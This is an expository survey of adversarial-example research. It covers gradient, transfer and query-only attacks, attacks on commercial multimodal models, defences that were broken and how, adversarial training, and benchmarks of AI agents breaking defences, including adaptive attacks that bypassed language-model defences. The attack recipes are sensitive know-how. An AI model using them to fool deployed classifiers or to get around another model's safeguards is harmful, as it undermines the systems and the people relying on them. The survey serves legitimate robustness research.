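By 2016 the linear explanation was generally accepted, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Carlini and Wagner found some support for it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). As they moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, the network's raw score for the target class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

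*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a stricter version of this explanation, in which the network is exactly linear in the region around the input. Many networks are made up of many linear pieces, so one can count the pieces that a line crosses. The line from the original image to an adversarial one crossed many, and directions from the fast gradient sign method tended to cross more than random directions did, so the strict version is false. But the network's output can still rise steadily along a line that crosses many pieces if their slopes are similar, so both findings can be right. The core of the explanation, that many small effects add up along one direction, does not require a single linear piece.

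### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method relies on the gradient at the original input, which becomes less accurate as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates it after every small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed PGD as the standard test of a network's robustness. For an l-infinity budget it works as follows:

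1. Choose the budget ε, a smaller step size α and a number of steps.
2. Start from a random point within ε of the original input x.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
4. Move every number by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
5. Project the result back into the allowed region: return any number that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.
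6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
7. Start again from other random points, and keep the result with the highest loss.

Suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. If it starts at 0.525 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 0.535, and the projection reduces it to 0.53.

The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, so the search could easily stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had almost the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better ones, though there could be isolated maxima that the search never reaches. The conjecture also depends on gradients large enough to follow, which the neural networks in the PDF experiments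 did not have.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. The version for the l2 norm is

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. The value of f is positive as long as a class other than the attacker's target has the highest score. If the target is "dog" and a picture scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", then f is 2.

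The parameter κ sets how far the target class's score must lead. When κ is 0, f stops falling once the score for "dog" equals the highest of the others, leaving the optimiser to shrink the change. If κ is 10, f keeps falling until "dog" leads by 10, which gives a more confident mistake. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack finds the smallest c that works by binary search.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner therefore write each pixel as x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimise v instead.

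The attack used raw scores because probabilities barely change near a confidently classified image. With the usual loss, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000, so no single value of c worked for the whole search. Raw scores gave a usable gradient throughout. They also let the attack break defensive distillation, which had made the ordinary gradients vanish.

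Carlini and Wagner compared their l-infinity version with the fast gradient sign method and with an iterative form of it similar to PGD. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, and they searched for the smallest budget at which it worked:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, small images: success rate | CIFAR-10: average change | ImageNet, large images: success rate | ImageNet: average change |
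|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 51% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.064 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% | 0.014 | 99% | 0.010 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.013 | 100% | 0.006 |

The average sizes of the changes cover only successful attacks. Most of the improvement came from taking many steps, and the more elaborate objective helped noticeably only on the large images.

The fast gradient sign method is useful for a quick check and fast enough to run inside a training loop. If it succeeds, the model is weak, but a failure proves little, since the method succeeded only 2% of the time on ImageNet. Measuring robust accuracy requires the strongest attack within a fixed budget, so PGD is the natural choice. The Carlini-Wagner attack is better suited to finding how close an input is to being misclassified, or whether an attacker can get a particular wrong answer with high confidence. For l2 changes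 it was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods. DeepFool, a faster method for finding small changes, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats. Its l2 changes on ImageNet were nearly three times as large as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.91 against 0.32).

### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who doesn't know the target's parameters can craft the attack on a substitute model. This often works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning an input made to fool one model often fools others.

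Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The smallest changes that fooled one network raised the error rate of a network trained on the other half from about 2% to only 5.9%. Enlarging the changes from 0.06 to 0.1 raised it to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Biggio and colleagues found that 100 files labelled by a PDF detector were enough to train a substitute for it. Attacks made on the substitute were nearly as successful as those made with full knowledge of the detector.

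These attackers still needed their own collection of realistic data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that a handful of examples is enough. To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, the attacker might collect ten images of each digit, ask the target to label them, and train a substitute network on those labels. From each image he then makes a new one by changing every pixel by a small amount, up or down according to the sign of the substitute's gradient for the label that the target gave. The substitute's output changes quickly in this direction, so labels for the new images reveal more about the target's decision boundary. He has the target label the new images, retrains the substitute, and repeats. Each round doubles the number of images, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. When Papernot and colleagues queried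 the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

They tested the method on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. With logistic regression substitutes, the rates were 96.19% for Amazon's classifier and 88.94% for Google's. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the Amazon and Google attacks used only 800 queries each.

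The researchers attacked models they had created through their own accounts. The Google service they used trains a model on the customer's data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes this service from Cloud Vision, which Google trained on large amounts of its own data. The experiments showed that an attacker can fool a model without knowing its design, but they did not test the companies' ready-made vision systems.

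### Why adversarial examples transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same linear argument to explain transfer. If adversarial examples fill broad regions, an attacker needs only a roughly correct direction. In the example with 3,072 inputs, suppose all the target's weights have size 0.01 and the attacker knows only the weights of a substitute. If the substitute has the correct sign for 75% of them, three quarters of the changes help the attacker and one quarter hurt. The score shifts by (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.96 = 0.48, half the shift possible with full knowledge. With 60% of the signs correct, the shift is 0.19, still about 11 times the effect of random noise. This is consistent with the finding that transfer works but requires larger changes to the input.

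The argument also requires different models to have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained on the same task have similar gradients because they learn similar weights. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with those of the target.

Similar weights might also explain why models often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on two simpler models. When both the deep network and a linear classifier were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds only to inputs near stored patterns, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not account for all of it.

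### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker can also estimate the target's gradient directly, without a substitute model. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one input value slightly, then lower it, and compare the two losses to get the slope for that value. The ZOO attack of 2017, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimated gradients this way. A full gradient takes two queries per input value, which is 6,144 queries for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and 301,056 for one of 224 by 224.

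Moving all the pixels at once is cheaper. The attacker picks k random directions u and calculates

∇L ≈ (1/k) Σ u · [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ

where σ is a small distance. Each pair of queries gives the slope along one direction, and the average points roughly along the true gradient. The attacker can use this estimate in PGD. Random search needs no gradient at all: he changes a patch of the picture at random and keeps the change if the loss rises.

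If the target returns only a label, small changes to the input usually don't change the output, because the label stays the same until the input crosses a boundary. Label-only attacks therefore work at the boundary. The attacker chooses a direction, finds a point along it that gets a wrong label, and uses binary search to find where the label changes. Ten queries narrow the location to about a thousandth of the original interval. The attacker then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer. One way is to try many small random steps from a point on the boundary and work out the boundary's orientation from the steps that give the wrong label.

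According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), label-only attacks are the most realistic kind but often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. Defenders can therefore store earlier queries and look for long runs of near-duplicates. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) and *GuidedRay* (2026) present new methods for making these attacks more efficient.

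### Results against multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Multimodal models accept pictures as well as text and answer in words. They usually don't return class probabilities, and a long series of queries can be expensive, so transferring an attack built on other models is an attractive alternative. In a typical attack, the attacker alters a source picture so that open models represent it internally much as they represent a target picture. The attacker then asks a commercial model to describe the altered picture, and counts the attack as a success if the description matches the target closely enough.

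*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model. The best earlier attack in the comparison averaged 45.2%. Success on GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 25.0% to 55.7%, but success on Claude Opus 5 rose by only 7.3 percentage points.

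Success rates depend on how close the match must be. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a test that requires a similarity of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its best attack met that threshold 3.3% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. The 66.7% figure must reflect a looser standard, because the average similarity in those experiments was 0.54, too low for two thirds of the answers to have reached 0.9. An outsider can therefore often push a model's description towards a chosen picture, but rarely gets a nearly exact match.

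Letting a model reason before it answers did not reliably help. In the same strict test, success fell from 3.8% to 3.3% on GPT-5.4 when the model reasoned first, but rose from 12.1% to 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.6.

Pictures made using one model can also waste another model's computing time. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) used an open model to make pictures that provoke very long answers. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, these pictures led to answers with 22.7% and 30.6% more words than those from an earlier attack of the same kind, although the test used only 50 images.

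Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used ALBEF, a small open model, to alter both pictures and captions, then asked other models whether each pair matched. The small GPT-5 models were harder to fool than the small GPT-4.1 models. But in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), one method succeeded on 69.2% of attempts against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against its successor, Claude 4.7.

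## Failed defences and the rules for testing them, from 2015

Researchers began to publish defences soon after the first gradient attacks. Most stopped the attacks that existed at the time but later failed against attacks designed to break them. Many failed because they had made adversarial examples harder for a particular algorithm to find without eliminating them.

### Defensive distillation

A classification network converts its raw scores Z into probabilities with the softmax function. Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adds a constant T to this function, called the temperature:

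pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. If the only classes are "cat" with a score of 5 and "dog" with a score of 3, the probability of "cat" is 88% at T = 1 but only 50.5% at T = 100.

The developer trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for every training picture, then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the original labels. In use, the second network runs at a temperature of 1. The idea was that probabilities contain more information than a single label, so the second network would learn a smoother function, and small changes to the input would affect its output less. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the small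 colour pictures of CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

The gradients shrank because of the change in temperature. Training at T = 100 divides every score by 100, so the network only reaches confident predictions if its scores grow about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. At T = 1 the scores are no longer divided by 100, so a lead of 5 for the right class becomes a lead of 500, and the probability of the other class drops to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls, even if the decision boundary is very close.

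Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses the raw scores, so it avoids this problem, and it succeeded on every picture they tried. When the attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, distillation raised the average l2 change it needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the picture is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the success rate of an older attack on handwritten digits from 91% to 0.5%, but had almost no effect on the size of the change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

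They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with the wrong class leading by a wide margin, and essentially all of them transferred to the distilled network. The margin had to be about twice as large as for transfer between two ordinary networks. The fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the scores by T to restore the gradients, and this result remained unexplained.

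### Attacking a classifier and its detector together

If a system can't classify adversarial examples correctly, it might at least detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, some looked for statistical differences from natural images, and others blurred or randomised the input.

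One of these detectors is a network whose output D(x) is positive if it judges the picture x to be adversarial. It caught 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who does know needs a picture that gets the wrong label from the classifier and a negative score from the detector. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their raw scores, and the extra class gets the score

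(D(x) + 1) × maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

If the highest ordinary score is 5, the extra class scores 7 and wins when D(x) is 0.4, but scores 3 and loses when D(x) is −0.4. A picture that the merged classifier puts in the attacker's target class therefore fools the original classifier and passes the detector. The attacker can calculate gradients through the merged classifier and so attack it like any other network. This attack always succeeded. The average l2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31 on digits and by less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

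If the attacker merges the two networks in a way that makes the loss vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, the attack fails and the detector looks much stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious loss often has this effect.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew about them, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detectors had learned to recognise features of the examples that particular attacks produced, and the new attacks' examples didn't share those features.

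*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences were not significantly harder to defeat than the individual defences. Each detector added to a combination gives the attacker another condition to include in the loss, but the attacker can still optimise for all of them together.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this kind of failure in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence has obfuscated gradients if its design leaves an attacker without gradients that can guide the search. They identified three causes and developed a way around each.

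Shattered gradients occur when the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. For example, a filter might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixel values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker passes the picture through the filter but calculates the gradient as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. Since 0.5 is close to 0.52, this gradient is a good guide. If it shows that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker keeps brightening the pixel until it passes 0.55, when the filter starts rounding it to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It works with any smooth function that resembles the step it replaces.

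Stochastic gradients come from randomness, such as resizing each picture by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradients over many draws to find a change that works on average, a technique called expectation over transformation.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in defences that run a long chain of computations, such as cleaning a picture repeatedly before classifying it. The gradient is a product of one factor per step, and fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵. The attacker can avoid the chain by searching only among pictures that the cleaning leaves unchanged.

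Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Within the budgets used in the original papers, the new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5% and 9% for two others. They only partially broke the seventh, which kept 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that three of the seven papers had added to their defences. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training and did not have obfuscated gradients. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy, consistent with its original claims.

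The same study lists signs that an attack has failed to follow the gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring the success rate to 100%, although the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

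An evaluator who sees any of these signs should distrust the reported robust accuracy. Seeing none of them is much weaker evidence that the figure is right, because the list may not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues note.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 developers commonly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences from leading conferences that had already been tested this way. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defence.

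In the same year Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between raw scores, which stays the same if all the scores grow by the same factor, as they do in a distilled network. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search over square patches, so it works even if the gradients are useless.

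A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models and, in all but one case, found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a separate ranking for each combination of dataset and budget, such as CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Its standard rules exclude models that use randomness, run an optimisation loop on each input, or have gradients that are mostly zero. A fixed set of attacks is least reliable in these cases, which closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients.

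A score on RobustBench is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and only a certificate provides a lower bound. Talluri describes a later attack that reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models, so the true figure can be lower than the score.

The score also applies to only one budget, measured by one norm. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri also reports that leading models show a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several norms, though this figure comes from a preprint by an independent researcher.

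### A defence that held up against AutoAttack

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, shows what AutoAttack can miss. The network receives copies of the picture at several resolutions, each with random noise. Extra classifiers make predictions from its intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes each class's third-highest score across the layers. An attacker therefore has to fool several layers.

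Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. When they ran an attack with an unlimited budget to produce a "cat", the result had cat-like features, which seemed encouraging because this is common for models that really are robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original attack. They retrained the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A strong enough attack should always find one, but the original attack did so only 60% of the time. They then trained models with the released code and attacked them with progressively stronger methods, all within a budget of 8/255:

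| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

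Replacing CrossMax, which had made the gradients useless, improved the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single technique. The test used only 100 pictures, so each figure could be off by several points, but the 50-point drop on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be chance. Every technique in the table already existed in 2020. Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defence now mostly requires careful use of known methods, and that AutoAttack alone is not enough. In their view, adversarial training is the only empirical approach that has not been broken.

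Fort found an error in the first version of their own evaluation. The evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured the budget for each from the previous attack's result, so the total change could be ten times the limit. In the corrected version, one program saves the attacked pictures and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

Researchers have also found problems in more established methods. Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture, then uses an image generator to remove both the noise and the attacker's change. As Talluri recounts, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that this defence fails when the attacker calculates the gradients correctly and takes enough random samples. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can produce misleading gradients under some training settings.

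### Language models as attackers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test whether an AI agent can do the careful tuning that adaptive attacks may require for each defence. The agent receives the code of a defence, a budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures. It breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half its original level. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that two researchers had rewritten as clear exercises for a self-study course.

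In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on real code. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke similar shares of the exercises (79% and 75%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and Sonnet 3.5 only 13%.

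The earlier version shows where agents got stuck. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real implementations to run in the form it needed. It calculated gradients for 22 of these, made a single-step attack work on 13, and broke 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it tried to calculate a gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version didn't have. Much of the difficulty therefore came from old and untidy software, which doesn't make a defence more secure.

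Researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, so the language models may have seen the solutions during training. However, giving the agent the published attack paper did not significantly improve its results. A successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the defence method itself fails, since some of the implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned. The results date from 2025, and language models have become better at programming since then.

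Adaptive attacks are just as important for chatbots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) got past twelve language-model defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

### The case for partial defences

Most of these tests assume an attacker with full access to the model, which few real attackers have. Defenders can reasonably argue that a defence is worthwhile if it makes an attack harder. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested whether nine defences do this, using black-box attackers of different strengths who adapt to the defence. Limits on queries can also make an attack considerably harder. If an attack takes 20,000 queries and a service allows each account 1,000 a day, the attacker needs 20 days or 20 accounts, and the operator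 has more time to notice.

Obfuscated gradients are a poor partial defence, because transfer attacks, like the one on distilled networks, don't use the target's gradients. Carlini and Wagner also defeated detectors whose parameters they didn't know by training substitute models. A useful partial defence has to move the decision boundary further from the inputs, restrict queries, or reject a substantial share of attacks.

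In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector that rejects a substantial share of the attacks that fool the classifier. A second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on attacks aimed at both networks. The system rejects a prediction if the verifier gives it a probability below a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of ordinary pictures are rejected. Of the attacks that fooled the classifier within an l-infinity budget of 8/255, 51% to 57% also got past the verifier, while 97% to 100% got past four standard detectors. An attacker with full access can discard the pictures that the verifier would reject before sending any, but an attacker without access has to send them to find out, and each rejection may alert the operator.

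The protection was much weaker against l2 attacks with a budget of 3.0. About 95% of these got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers, but only 38% did on a third dataset, STL-10. The size of the pictures may explain the difference. CIFAR-10 and SVHN use colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, where an l-infinity budget of 8/255 limits the l2 change to 1.74. The l2 attacks could therefore make much larger changes than any the verifier was trained on. STL-10 pictures are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the same l-infinity budget allows l2 changes of up to 5.2.

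## Adversarial training and why robustness is costly, from 2017

Adversarial training held up when Athalye and colleagues tested it in 2018, but it requires a lot of computation and is only partly effective. The best published network trained this way still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and it is somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures than a normally trained network. Researchers disagree about why.

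### The min-max objective

Instead of the ordinary average loss, Mądry and colleagues minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

min over θ: E[ max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over pictures x with labels y, and S is the set of changes within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the developer's. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, one training step works as follows:

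1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and attack each picture with seven steps of PGD, using a step size of 2/255.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the attacked pictures, using their original labels.
4. Move the parameters a small step against this gradient.

Step 3 treats the attacked pictures as fixed, although the best attack changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. For example, suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the parameter and the attacker chooses δ. The attacker's best choice is δ = θ, which makes the loss θ²/2, with a slope of θ. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a neural network attacked with PGD, but in practice the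 loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

Step 2 needs a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method at this budget, the network overfitted to the narrow range of examples that method produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every picture the same label, even though they could learn to classify unaltered pictures.

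Adversarial training reduced the large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Each training update also required seven extra forward and backward passes through the network. Researchers later trained game-playing agents and robots in a similar way.

### What raised robust accuracy

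Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right without an attack but which are close enough to the decision boundary for an attack within the budget to push them across it. For the CIFAR-10 network above, the natural error is 12.7% and the boundary error is 41.5%, so it misclassifies 54.2% of pictures under attack.

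Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′: D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. In the second, D measures how much the network's probabilities for the attacked picture x′ differ from those for the original, whatever the true label is. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. In a toy example, inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips exactly makes no natural errors, but an attacker with budget ε can fool it on every input. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. A small β leads to the first classifier and a large β to the second. On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with about 47% for the best defence that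 Athalye and colleagues had tested.

Extra data also helped, even without labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels the extra pictures, and the robust network then trains on them together with the original labelled set. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this method with TRADES. On RobustBench, a 2019 network trained with unlabelled pictures has a robust accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack. Later researchers made the extra pictures with image generators, which removed the limit on how many they could use.

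Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the current record with a larger network and 300 million generated pictures. The table shows what each gain cost:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | What training required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | Seven attack steps per update |
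| With extra unlabelled pictures, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | The attack steps, plus a second network to label the extra pictures |
| Small network with generated pictures, 2021 | 87.35% | 58.50% | 100 million generated pictures |
| 79 million parameters, 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% | The same computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% |
| Largest network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | More than 10²¹ arithmetic operations |

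The 2017 figure was measured with PGD and the others with AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so the table slightly understates the progress. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the largest network still ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in June 2026. The leaderboard may be missing recent work, since the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from it a month later date from 2018 to 2024.

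### The scaling law and the human comparison

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far this approach can go. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated pictures. The formula predicted the results on two sets of pictures that had played no part in the fit. It also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had, which is why a network less than a third of its size could beat it with the same computation.

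The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect data and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Much of this computation goes to the attacks, since a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. The estimate of 10³⁰ is very uncertain because it extrapolates to nearly a billion times the computation of the largest run.

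To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the best network. The people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 pictures the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

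A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore not a sensible goal. But the invalid pictures account for only 7 of the 26 percentage points the network is missing, and without them its robust accuracy is still only 79.49%. The human figure is not directly comparable, because the attacks targeted the network and not the people. The close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck.

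### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that their adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all attacked training pictures but only 47% of attacked test pictures. The network had enough capacity to fit the training set robustly, but that robustness did not fully carry over to new pictures.

They proved that such a gap can arise in a simple problem. Each input is a list of d numbers. The average input is θ for one class and −θ for the other, where the entries of θ are about 1 in size. Each example is its class average plus random noise in every entry, with a standard deviation on the order of d^¼. A learner with a single example x and its label y (+1 or −1) can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in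 new examples and largely cancels out. The score of a new example is therefore about d in size with the correct sign, and the classifier is almost always right.

An attacker can exploit the noise in the weights to shift the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. This shift is on the order of ε × d × d^¼, which exceeds d once ε is larger than about d^−¼. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the attack stops working when n is larger than about ε²√d. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed is proportional to √d, which is 100 for 10,000 input values, while one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better.

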